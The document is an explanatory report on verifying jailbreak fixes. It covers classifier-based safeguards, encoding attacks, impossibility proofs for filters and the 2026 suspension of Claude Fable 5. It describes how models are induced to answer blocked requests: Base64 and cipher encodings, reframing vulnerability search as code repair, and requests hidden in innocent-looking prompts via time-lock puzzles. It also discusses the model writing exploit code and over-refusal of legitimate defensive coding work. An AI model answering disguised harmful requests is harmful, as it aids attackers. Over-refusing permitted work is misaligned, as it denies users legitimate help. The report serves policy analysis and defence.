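# Whether jailbreak fixes can be verified, and what the lack of a known solution to encoding attacks means

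## Jailbreaks, fixes and what it means to verify one

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets an AI model to give help its safeguards are meant to block, such as instructions for producing a nerve agent or code for breaking into a company's network. A safeguard is anything that stops misuse of a model once people outside the company that made it can use it. Users were sharing a jailbreak called "Do Anything Now" soon after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Since then, a routine has developed in which someone finds a jailbreak and reports it, and the developer changes the safeguards in response (a fix) and announces that the fix works.

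Outsiders have trouble checking that announcement, especially for encoding attacks. These are jailbreaks that put the request, the answer or both in a form the model can read but the safeguard does not recognise.

### The path of one request

Suppose a user asks a chatbot, in plain English, how to purify a restricted chemical. The developer has already decided what kind of access the user's account gets. Anthropic, for example, offers one underlying model under two names, Fable and Mythos. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

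The request then goes to a classifier, a separate and usually smaller AI system that blocks text that looks harmful. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described the design that Anthropic has since built on. They wrote a list of permitted and forbidden topics (explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, purifying restricted chemicals is not) and had a language model generate thousands of example conversations from it. They varied the examples by translating, paraphrasing and wrapping them in known jailbreaks, then trained one classifier on inputs and another on outputs. The input classifier would very probably block the plain request about the chemical.

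If it does not, the request reaches the model, which may still refuse it. A language model first learns from a huge amount of text (pretraining), and developers then train it to decline certain requests. This refusal training becomes part of the model itself. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, the model alone refused only 14% of jailbreak attempts, and adding classifiers around it raised the figure above 95%. Refusal training has improved since. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the company's own set of cyber jailbreaks, against 59% for its predecessor. The two companies used different attacks, so their percentages can't be compared.

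Once the model begins to answer, the output classifier scores the text as it appears and can cut it off mid-sentence. Attackers exposed a weakness in this layer by getting models to refer to dangerous chemicals by innocent names, which a classifier that scored only the answer did not flag. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore replaced the input classifier with one that scores the answer together with the prompt that produced it. This takes more computing, so they first run a lighter check on all traffic and pass only suspicious conversations to the larger classifier. In their final system, the lighter check is a probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal numbers as it runs.

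Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes the same two stages for cybersecurity. On most of the company's products, an older, less capable model answers flagged requests instead of Fable. A user whose request is "blocked" may therefore still get an answer, but a weaker one.

Monitoring comes last, after the conversation ends. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* product page says the company keeps conversations for 30 days by default to look for misuse. Monitoring cannot take back an answer, but it can help the developer find a jailbreak that nobody reported or an account worth closing.

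Engineers call this arrangement defence in depth. Every layer misses some attacks, but an attack has to get past all of them to succeed. How much the extra layers help depends on whether they miss the same attacks. If three layers each miss one attack in ten and fail independently, one attack in a thousand gets through. If they all miss the same attacks, one in ten gets through, and the second and third layers add nothing. The obvious way for this to happen is for attacks to be disguised in a way that no layer can read.

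### Counting what gets through

Jailbreaks differ in how many kinds of blocked request they work on. Suppose a developer tests its model on ten questions that together cover the steps of making a weapon. A technique that gets detailed answers to nine of them is a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a whole class of blocked requests, while a technique that gets an answer to only one is narrow. Sharma and colleagues concentrated on universal jailbreaks because a person without training needs help at many steps and cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one. The meaning of "universal" is not quite settled. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, counts a jailbreak as universal when the same added text works on many different requests, potentially in unrelated fields, whereas the developers' own tests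 look for breadth within one field.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds a milder category, the minor jailbreak. The company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin. A minor jailbreak gets only requests in this margin past the classifiers.

The most common measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts on a stated set of requests that get a harmful answer. If testers make 200 attempts and 10 succeed, the rate is 5%. But an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who tried 20 times would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

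The rate also depends on what the testers count as harmful. Sharma and colleagues scored each answer against a list of technical points and compared the score with an unguarded model's. They invited 405 people to attack an early version of their system so that its weaknesses could be fixed, an exercise known as red-teaming. Nobody got answers to all ten test questions at half the unguarded model's level of detail. When the researchers required roughly the full level of detail, nobody got more than six. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it answered more than five of eight questions at the half-detail mark. These are all reasonable choices, but each would give a different rate for the same attack.

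A false positive is a harmless request that a safeguard blocks. Out of a million harmless requests, a rate of 0.38% means 3,800 frustrated users and a rate of 0.05% means 500. Those are realistic figures. Sharma and colleagues' classifiers added 0.38 percentage points to refusals in ordinary use, and Cunningham and colleagues got the share of ordinary traffic that their system flagged down to 0.05%. (A few of the flagged requests were presumably harmful, so the true false positive rates would be slightly lower.)

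Success rates and false positives have to be read together, since a classifier that blocked everything would stop every attack. Anthropic's figures for Fable 5.1 show a small trade-off between the two. Without its outer safeguards or any standing instructions from the company, the model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of clearly harmful requests and refused none of the harmless ones. With the standing instructions that Anthropic's consumer app supplies, it responded harmlessly to 99.53% of the harmful requests but refused 0.34% of the harmless ones. Fixes can also add false positives. The classifier that Anthropic trained in June 2026 in response to a reported jailbreak also flagged more routine coding work. Developers can sometimes reduce false positives later. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports an update that cut the number of biology queries handed to a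 weaker model by about 85%.

### What an encoding is

An encoding is a rule for rewriting text in other symbols so that anyone who knows the rule can recover the original. Base64 is a common one, which email programs use to send attachments as plain text. In Base64 the sentence "Tea is at four." becomes

`VGVhIGlzIGF0IGZvdXIu`

A computer stores each character of ordinary English text as eight binary digits. Base64 takes three characters (24 digits) at a time, splits the digits into four groups of six, and replaces each group with a symbol from a fixed table of 64. "Tea" becomes "VGVh". The process uses no secret key, so any computer can reverse it.

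Letter substitution is even simpler. Replacing every letter with the next one in the alphabet turns the same sentence into "Ufb jt bu gpvs." A filter that searches for the word "tea" will miss it in both versions. A filter can decode Base64 because it is a published standard, but a user can make up a practically unlimited number of substitution tables and explain them to the model in the same conversation. Encoding attacks also include looser schemes, such as Morse code or an agreement to call one thing by the name of another.

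### Why a model can read what it never learned to refuse

The standard explanation of why refusal training fails comes from an early paper on jailbreaks, *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposed two reasons. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to follow instructions as well as to refuse harmful ones, and a prompt can make those aims conflict. The second, which matters more for encodings, is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than refusal training does, including Base64, ciphers and dozens of minor languages, so the model learns to understand them. Refusal examples are mostly in ordinary prose. When a harmful request is encoded, the model can still understand it but may not refuse it.

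Wei and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo could understand little of requests written in Base64. The more capable GPT-4 understood them and complied with 34% of a set of 32 harmful requests, compared with 3% when the same requests were in plain English. Its ability to read Base64 had also made it vulnerable to this attack. They concluded that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, a condition they called safety-capability parity. They applied this condition to classifiers too, since a classifier that cannot decode Base64 cannot flag a harmful request written in it. Classifiers are usually smaller than the models they guard, so meeting this condition is not trivial.

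GPT-4 is long out of date, and developers now train against disguises of this sort. Sharma and colleagues trained their input classifier to block any attempt to set up coded communication, whatever the code. But *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still builds on the explanation. The explanation also fits the results of a public attack competition that Davies described in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the red-teaming done at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Davies reported that more capable models were only slightly harder to jailbreak, and that the large gains came from companies' deliberate spending on safeguards.

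Mismatched generalization remains a hypothesis. Wei and colleagues could not inspect how the commercial models had been trained, and acknowledged that their confirmation was indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls their account prominent, but says researchers still do not understand the specific causes of the failure well. If the hypothesis is right, teaching a model or a classifier to recognise one encoding does not guarantee that it will recognise another, so anyone judging a fix has to measure how far it carries over to other encodings.

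### Three things "the fix works" can mean

Suppose a tester sends a developer twenty prompts, all written with the one-letter shift, that get harmful answers. The developer retrains a classifier and announces that the fix works. This could mean any of three things, which need quite different evidence.

The weakest claim, the prompt claim, is that the safeguards now block the twenty reported prompts. To check it, someone reruns each prompt several times, because a model can answer the same prompt differently. The test should use the same system that customers use. During Sharma and colleagues' red-teaming exercise, one apparent universal jailbreak came from an implementation error that let text through after the output classifier had flagged it. A test of the classifier alone would have missed the error. The checker also needs the false positive rate before and after the change.

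Developers do collect this sort of evidence. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes regression testing, which means rerunning jailbreaks from earlier rounds to check that they still fail. Anthropic says its June 2026 classifier blocks a reported technique in over 99% of cases, which is also evidence for a prompt claim, or for a claim only slightly broader.

The class claim is that the safeguards now block every attack of the same kind, so testers first have to define the kind. "One-letter shifts" is a small class, "letter substitutions" is a very large one, and "encodings" has no clear boundary. A two-letter shift turns the sentence about tea into "Vgc ku cv hqwt.", and only an experiment can show whether a classifier trained on the one-letter version would catch it. The evidence has to come from variants that the developer did not train on, especially adaptive attacks,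 which people design with knowledge of the defence and adjust until they work. CNAS asks for part of this when it recommends that the US government reproduce each reported attack "and its variants". One successful variant refutes the class claim, while even a hundred failed ones support it only for the sorts of variants the testers thought to try.

A system claim is that the whole arrangement is now safe enough to release or keep running. OpenAI made such a claim in September 2026, when it wrote that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release. Anthropic considers full robustness "probably impossible", and Davies reported that the institute's team had broken every model it had tried, so no developer can sensibly claim that jailbreaks no longer exist. A system claim therefore needs a stated level of acceptable harm and tests of all the layers working together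 against attacks unrelated to the reported one. It also needs an estimate of the residual risk, which is the risk of harm that remains after all safeguards and fixes are in place. Developers in other dangerous industries set out this reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

Each of these claims can hold while another fails. In Wei and colleagues' tests, an early Claude model resisted every role-play jailbreak, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to, but for every harmful request in the main test set, some other kind of attack succeeded. A class claim about role-play would have been roughly true of that model even though a system claim would have been false. In June 2026, Anthropic argued that the jailbreak reported to it had exposed only capabilities that several weaker, widely available models also had.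 If that was right (and the company had an obvious interest in saying so), the system could have been safe enough even with the jailbreak still open.

Researchers and others working on jailbreaks disagree about what a developer should have to prove. Some hold that a developer must show it has fixed a known jailbreak before it releases the model. This demand became a practical issue in June 2026, when a reported jailbreak led to the suspension of Claude Fable 5. Others answer that nobody can prove a filter stops every encoding attack, because users can always invent another encoding. A third group would measure robustness by the time, skill and money an attack requires, and judge a fix by how much it increases them.

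## The view that a known jailbreak must be fixed before release

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) recounts that Anthropic had repeatedly called its Mythos models too good at hacking to release to the public. Claude Fable 5, which the company released on June 9, 2026, is Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards. On this view, only those safeguards made the model fit for public release, so if someone finds a way past them, Anthropic loses its own reason for calling the release safe. It should therefore withdraw the model until it has closed the gap, much as a carmaker stops selling a car with faulty brakes.

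Someone who holds this view can accept that every model has undiscovered jailbreaks and still worry more about a known one, because one team has already found it and others may soon find it too. The developer is also a poor judge of how serious the jailbreak is, since it earns money for as long as the model stays on sale. Withdrawing a model is easier than recalling a car and, unlike a cyberattack, can be reversed. Customers reach Fable over the internet, so Anthropic can switch it off in an evening and switch it on again later.

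Trump administration officials made parts of this case in June 2026. One complained in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that Anthropic had released the model knowing a jailbreak could happen: "They came to every fork in the road and took the wrong fork." A source familiar with the government's thinking said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* that if the company had "moved to fix or pause access, this would have never happened". David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, wrote on X that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the jailbreak or pull the model. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, Sacks said the government had acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift its restrictions once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak. A source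 close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had not refused to resolve the issue.

The first official and Sacks were objecting to different things. Every developer releases models that somebody may one day jailbreak, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company suspects that no provider can currently prevent this. But a developer can choose to stop selling a model once somebody has demonstrated a jailbreak, so it could at least obey a rule that required this. Anthropic thought even this rule would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government applied it to the whole industry. An administration official partly answered this concern, telling Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because they were less capable than Mythos. But this exempts other companies only until they catch up. By early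 July, OpenAI was holding back its next model, GPT-5.6, during daily technical talks about its release.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private groups spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak. A source close to the company said that Anthropic had also told the government about the planned release several times and that the government had not objected.

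Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable in the days after the launch. Its researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then turned its output, by hand and in several steps, into scripts that test whether the repairs work. This description comes from Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company, wrote it after reading the Amazon paper, which Anthropic had sent her. Anthropic adds that in one case Fable also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. The technique got past the safeguards by presenting a task they block as one they allow, and it involved no encoding.

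Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak promptly. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they sent him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not just Anthropic's. The White House then asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to check Amazon's findings, and the agency concluded that users could remove the safeguards, according to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*. The NSA may have already formed a view, since Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, report that it was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable was released.

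On the afternoon of June 12, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company. Anthropic did not comply, and at 5:21pm it received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring government approval before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that night. An export control was an odd remedy for faulty safeguards, since as written it would have left Americans free to keep using a jailbroken Fable. But Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that when Amodei realised the models would have to go offline, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, replied that this was the goal.

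Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. By June 16 the talks had stalled, and officials were insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass, according to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan. This was a far bigger demand than the one Sacks had described three days earlier. A developer can try to fix one reported jailbreak, but to show that no jailbreak exists, it would have to rule out every possible input. Many security experts told reporters that all current models can be jailbroken in some way and that they knew of no technical fix.

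The two sides kept working on the narrower problem. According to a US official, Anthropic wanted to prove it had already resolved the issue. The NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, said its changes weren't good enough, and Anthropic made more. On June 26 the government restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned on July 1.

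### How serious the jailbreak was

Anthropic's main defence was that weaker models could do the same. To support this, it ran the tasks from Amazon's report on several of them, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. These models found the same flaws that Fable had found. Every model the company tried could also reproduce the single demonstration of an exploit, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5.

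This is good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report did not put anyone in much new danger, but weaker evidence about the jailbreak itself. The researchers used flaws that were already public or that they had planted, and if Haiku can handle a task, Fable's success at it does not show how much of Fable's greater ability the jailbreak unlocked. To find that out, someone would have to try the same technique on code whose flaws only a Mythos-level model can find.

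Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that nobody could give Fable the whole Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and ask it for all the security bugs. He added that Amazon was not claiming otherwise. He said the jailbroken Fable could produce a "proof of concept" for a flaw, which helps defenders as well as attackers, but that only the Mythos models could turn one into a complete automated attack.

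The government might have known something worse. Nolan (2026), in *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model*, relays a Semafor report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. If it had, the case for acting within hours would be much stronger. But Semafor could not establish what evidence the officials had, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos in their talks. Officials released few details of what had alarmed them, as the Wall Street Journal reporter Amrith Ramkumar told PBS in Sy and Hudgins' *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*.

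Moussouris doubted that there was a jailbreak. In her assessment, Amazon's researchers had only got Fable to repair code, explain why the repair mattered and write tests to confirm that it worked, all of which defenders need to ask an AI to do. She co-wrote the international standards for handling reports of security flaws and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, so her opinion deserves some weight, although Anthropic chose to show her the paper. Still, Fable had refused to look for the flaws when the researchers asked directly, and they got much the same help by asking differently. That fits the usual definition of a jailbreak, even if the help was harmless. Her real disagreement is with Anthropic's decision to block such work.

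Stamos also organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. When SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders experts urge feds not to block Fable access* appeared, the letter had 126 signatures, at least 26 of them from current and former heads of security. The signatories called Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and said the suspension had taken "the best models away from defenders". Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security start-up, complained that the letter's statements "contradict each other". Both claims about the models can be true if the best models are only slightly better than the rest, but then defenders lost little from the suspension.

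Moussouris wrote that the colleagues who signed with her had not yet read Amazon's paper. Their signatures are therefore useful evidence that defenders want tools like Fable, but little evidence of what Amazon found.

### What Anthropic had to show

Nobody met the demand for safeguards that cannot be bypassed. Anthropic trained the new classifier, which it said blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It said the model may still give information in a very small fraction of cases, but not in enough detail to help an attacker.

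This is not much stronger evidence than the prompt claim. Anthropic's post omits how many attempts the figure is based on and whether they included variants absent from the classifier's training data. Attackers can also try repeatedly, so the protection is weaker than the figure suggests. The figure is not evidence about unrelated techniques such as encoding attacks.

According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". This judges the safeguards as a whole, so it might support the broader system claim. But Anthropic, whose product was being tested, reported the judgement without numbers or any stated level of acceptable harm. The judgement also covers the old safeguards, which the government had considered bad enough to force the model offline. If both versions were extraordinarily strong, the judgement doesn't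 show how much the fix added.

A US official gave Axios a quite different-sounding account, in which CAISI and the NSA rejected Anthropic's first changes. The two accounts are compatible, since CAISI could have thought the safeguards were strong overall but that Anthropic had not adequately fixed this one gap. If the official was right, the episode is also the best practical argument for the view. Anthropic arrived in Washington believing it had solved the problem, and outside testers with the power to keep the model off the market made it do more. The argument is weaker because the agencies did not publicly say what standard they were applying, so another developer could not use the episode to work out what it would have to pass.

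The fix also caused more false positives in routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris pointed out that this is the daily work of defence, and that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos. She had earlier written that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without weakening the model for defenders. Anthropic's figure suggests that a classifier can block the behaviour, but she seems to have been right that doing so makes the model less useful to defenders.

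### Software patches and product recalls

Sacks wanted Anthropic to patch the jailbreak, as companies do with flaws in ordinary software. Suppose a program reserves space for a 20-character name but never checks the length, so a longer name spills into neighbouring memory and lets an attacker take over the machine. A programmer can find the line responsible and add a check. A test with a 21-character name will fail before the change and pass after it, no matter who runs it or how often. Because the programmer understands the cause, they don't need to test every longer name separately.

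A classifier has no such line. Its behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical settings, which training adjusts together. The developer can add examples of the attack to the training data, retrain, and measure how often the new version catches it. But that rate covers only the prompts tested, and without a known cause for the failure, the developer can't work out how the classifier will handle others. Retraining can also change how the classifier responds to requests the developer didn't mean to affect, as Fable's users found when they tried to debug their code.

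Software patches can fail too, because programmers sometimes repair one route to a flaw and miss another. Some jailbreaks also come from ordinary bugs. In Anthropic's earlier red-teaming exercise, for example, a bug let answers through after a classifier had flagged them, and a programmer could trace and test that bug in the usual way. A developer reporting a jailbreak fix could usefully say whether it corrects an ordinary bug.

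A software patch and a jailbreak fix also differ in what they take away from honest users. No honest user of the program above wants a name to spill into memory, so the patch removes nothing they want. But many honest users want Fable to repair their code, so Anthropic had to decide how much of that work to block, which no test can settle.

Software practice also gives little support to immediate withdrawal. A researcher who finds a flaw normally tells the maker privately and allows time for a repair, and the product usually stays on sale in the meantime. The open letter made a similar request, for transparent enforcement with "appropriate time given to remediate" (quoted in Defense One, 2026). Supporters of the suspension could reply that a patch for ordinary software takes time to reach millions of machines, whereas Anthropic can change its classifiers centrally. That is a fair reason to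 expect a faster fix, but not much reason to expect one within 90 minutes.

A product recall is closer to what the officials wanted, and Anthropic itself objected to "recalling" a model over a narrow jailbreak. Recalls work for cars partly because the repair has a clear end. The maker replaces the faulty brakes, and nobody is out looking for a new way to make them fail. Regulators also need some idea of how dangerous a fault must be before they act, and in June 2026 there was no agreed scale for the severity of a jailbreak. (Anthropic and several partners began drafting one afterwards.)

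Amazon's technique was a single method that Anthropic could describe and train against. If Amazon had reported an encoding attack instead, Anthropic could have blocked the encoding in the report, but the government would have had to decide whether an attack using a different encoding counted as the same flaw or a new one.

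## The view that no filter can close encoding attacks

In a letter substitution, any of 26 letters can stand for A, any of the remaining 25 for B, and so on. That makes 26!, or about 4 × 10²⁶, possible tables. A filter that tried a billion of them every second would need about 13 billion years to try them all. Combining different kinds of rules makes the number larger still. There are 10!, or about 3.6 million, ways to shuffle the letters within each block of ten, so a substitution followed by a shuffle gives about 1.5 × 10³³ encodings. A second substitution would add nothing, because two substitutions in a row are equivalent to a single one. *Jailbreaking Large Language Models in Infinitely Many Ways* (Goldstein, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that the same request can be expressed in infinitely many ways, including ciphers, minor languages and ordinary paraphrases, and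 that safeguards have to deal with all of them.

A developer cannot close encoding attacks by listing them, because blocking one reported substitution table leaves an attacker practically all the others. But a rule can cover infinitely many cases without listing them, as a test for even numbers does by checking only the last digit. A filter could likewise block every encoding of a request if it recognised what the request meant or refused any text it could not read.

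Recognising the meaning is less hard than the number of possible codes suggests. The user has to explain the table to the model, or choose one that the model can work out for itself, so a filter that reads the same conversation has the same information. People solve newspaper cryptograms without the table by using letter frequencies, since E is common in English and Q is rare. Goldstein and colleagues, who wrote mainly about attacks, suggest making the model always write out the decoded message, whatever the user tells it. A filter could then read the plain text, so this one defence would cover many codes.

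Refusing unreadable text is simpler but blocks honest users. Programmers paste Base64 into chatbots when debugging, and biologists paste long strings of letters that represent proteins. Refusing such text also doesn't stop attacks that use agreed code names, which look like ordinary English.

The count therefore rules out only the crudest kind of filter. Several computer scientists have tried to prove the stronger claim that even a filter that evaluates meaning must sometimes fail.

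### Judging what a text means

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, define a filter as a function that leaves a permitted text alone and replaces a forbidden one with something permitted, such as a refusal. If P is the set of permitted texts, then

`f(x) = x if x is in P; otherwise f(x) = x′, where x′ is in P`

They distinguish two ways of deciding what belongs in P. A syntactic rule, such as a ban on every word on a list, depends only on the text's characters. A semantic rule, such as a ban on instructions for tax fraud, depends on what the text means or does. Safeguards against weapons and hacking need semantic rules.

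Glukhov and colleagues start with requests that contain programs, and apply a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. Rice proved that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. To see why, suppose an algorithm could always decide correctly whether a program is harmful. Take any program A, and write a new program that runs A in isolation and then, if A finishes, deletes the user's files. The new program is harmful exactly when A finishes, so we could use the algorithm to decide whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

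This matters for encodings because a prompt with decoding instructions is a kind of program. Glukhov and colleagues argue that a filter must run the model to determine what such a prompt leads to.

They also admit that Rice's theorem does not technically apply to real systems, since prompts have a maximum length and computers have limited memory. They cite virus detection as evidence that the problem is still hard in practice. The problem is hard, but antivirus software is useful even though no program can detect every virus. Rice's theorem rules out a filter that is right about every program. A filter can still run the decoding instructions for one second and refuse any that have not finished by then, though it will sometimes refuse harmless programs.

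*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) describes this trade-off. When no algorithm can decide a policy exactly and the model could output any text, every filter misjudges infinitely many outputs. A filter that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted outputs. Infinitely many errors can still be rare. There are infinitely many powers of ten, for example, but only nine are below a billion. The paper also states that "none of this shows that guardrails are ineffective". The result does count against the demand that US officials reportedly made in June 2026 for safeguards that nobody could bypass. If a regulator defines forbidden output by its meaning or effect, no developer can meet the requirement exactly by inspecting outputs.

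Glukhov and colleagues have another theorem that does hold for texts of limited length, and it deals directly with encodings. It needs two assumptions:

- The model can apply any reversible transformation that the user describes to its own answer.
- If a text is forbidden, then every disguised version of it is forbidden too, provided the user knows how to undo the disguise.

Now suppose a filter permits some outputs and forbids others. Let g be a rule that turns each text in a set of forbidden texts into a different permitted text. When the model outputs one of these permitted texts, it may be giving an innocent answer, or it may have applied g to a forbidden text. The filter has no information about whether the user has the rule for undoing g, so it has to forbid the output, which contradicts the assumption that the output is permitted. Only a filter that permits everything or forbids everything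 avoids this contradiction.

The proof is correct, but the second assumption is extreme. "Tea is at four." could stand for any message if the user has the right codebook. But a codebook that turns harmless sentences into a recipe must already contain the recipe, so its owner does not need the model. Glukhov and colleagues partly accept this, noting that attackers usually don't know the forbidden answer in advance and would need a general method such as encryption. If a user and a model could agree on a secret key, a filter with access only to their messages could not decode them, but it could still detect that they were gibberish and block them.

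As Glukhov and colleagues point out, the theorem also applies only to filters that examine just the output. It therefore doesn't cover Anthropic's newer classifier, which scores the answer together with the prompt. It also doesn't cover safeguards that read the model's internal state, although Glukhov and colleagues doubt that anyone could guarantee such safeguards are reliable.

Their hardest example to block is a system that can give only two different answers. Each answer can still convey one binary digit, so a user could in principle extract any text over enough separate conversations. A 1,000-word document of about 6,000 characters would take some 48,000 conversations. No filter that checks each answer separately can rule this out, but a company that monitors its accounts would have a good chance of noticing.

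To get a guarantee, Glukhov and colleagues suggest letting the model choose only from templates that people have checked in advance. An email assistant could work this way, with one template for scheduling a meeting and another for setting a reminder. This would not work for a general chatbot, because hardly anyone would pay for one that can say only what its developer has already written.

### A proof based on Gödel's theorem

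In June 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced another proof. According to the announcement, *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model*, NIST senior scientist Apostol Vassilev showed that "there is no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust". NIST compares this to Kurt Gödel's proof that no finite set of axioms can establish every truth of mathematics.

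The proof in Vassilev (2025), *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, does not support that conclusion. It adapts a version of Gödel's theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. Let x be a forbidden prompt, and consider the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n". Suppose a checker could verify a proof of this statement for some x. Then a short program could search through all prompts and proofs, find such an x and print it. The program grows with n only because it has to contain n, which takes few digits to write, so for a large enough n the program is much shorter than n. But it prints x, which contradicts the statement. So for an n that large, the checker can never verify the statement for any prompt, even though it is true of infinitely many.

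The unprovable fact here is about the length of computer programs, and a filter can block a prompt without knowing the shortest program that prints it. Vassilev even defines the set of prompts in the proof as those that the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks". Vassilev concludes from the theorem that some prompts will evade any policy, but a policy that blocks every prompt is a counterexample.

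A further theorem covers real models, which accept prompts only up to a fixed length, but it has the same problem. Vassilev's stronger point is that there are far too many possible prompts to test them all, but this is the counting argument again and has the same gap.

NIST's practical advice does not depend on the proof. It recommends constant red-teaming, regular updates to the safeguards and preparing to recover quickly when an attack succeeds. Vassilev says the goal is to make new exploits take more resources than attackers have, which is reasonable whether or not perfect safeguards are possible.

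### Filters with less computing power than the model

In a theoretical paper, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) ask what happens if an attacker hides a request behind a computation that the model can carry out but the filter cannot. Such computations exist because a company runs its filters on every conversation, and so gives them less compute than the model.

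They use a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve. The version in their proof dates from 1996. Its maker multiplies two large prime numbers, p and q, to get n, then picks a number r and a number of steps t. The solution is

`r^(2^t) mod n`

where "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. Anyone can find the solution by starting with r and squaring it t times, keeping only the remainder each time. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so extra computers don't help.

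The puzzle's maker has a shortcut because they know the two primes. Suppose p = 5 and q = 11, so n = 55, with r = 2 and t = 10. A solver who starts from 2 and squares ten times, keeping the remainder after division by 55 each time, gets 4, 16, 36, 31, 26, 16, 36, 31, 26 and finally 16. The maker can calculate (5 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 40. A standard theorem then lets the maker replace the exponent, 2¹⁰ = 1,024, with its remainder after division by 40, which is 24. The result, 2²⁴ mod 55, is also 16. The shortcut saves nothing in an example this small, but with primes hundreds of digits long and t at a billion, the maker needs a few thousand steps while the solver needs a billion.

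Ball and colleagues then hide the puzzle in an innocent prompt. A program that writes requests for poems makes many random choices of wording, and an attacker can replace those choices with data. In the proof, the data are a puzzle and a harmful request, encrypted so that only the puzzle's solution unlocks it. The resulting prompt still reads like a request for a poem. The model recovers the data from the wording, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. A filter that cannot run for t steps cannot distinguish this wording from the program's usual random wording. If it could, it could be used to break the puzzle in fewer than t steps, which the proof assumes is impossible.

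According to the theorem, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist an attacker and a model such that no filter much faster than the model can separate the attacker's prompts from innocent ones. The attacker needs about as much computing as the innocent source.

Ball and colleagues' theorem shows that no filtering method works for every conceivable model, but it leaves open whether a good filter exists for Claude or GPT. Their proof constructs a model that searches the wording of its prompts for hidden puzzles. No company has a reason to build such a model, and they admit that its behaviour may be contrived. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) overstates the theorem by concluding that it should hold for any filter-based system.

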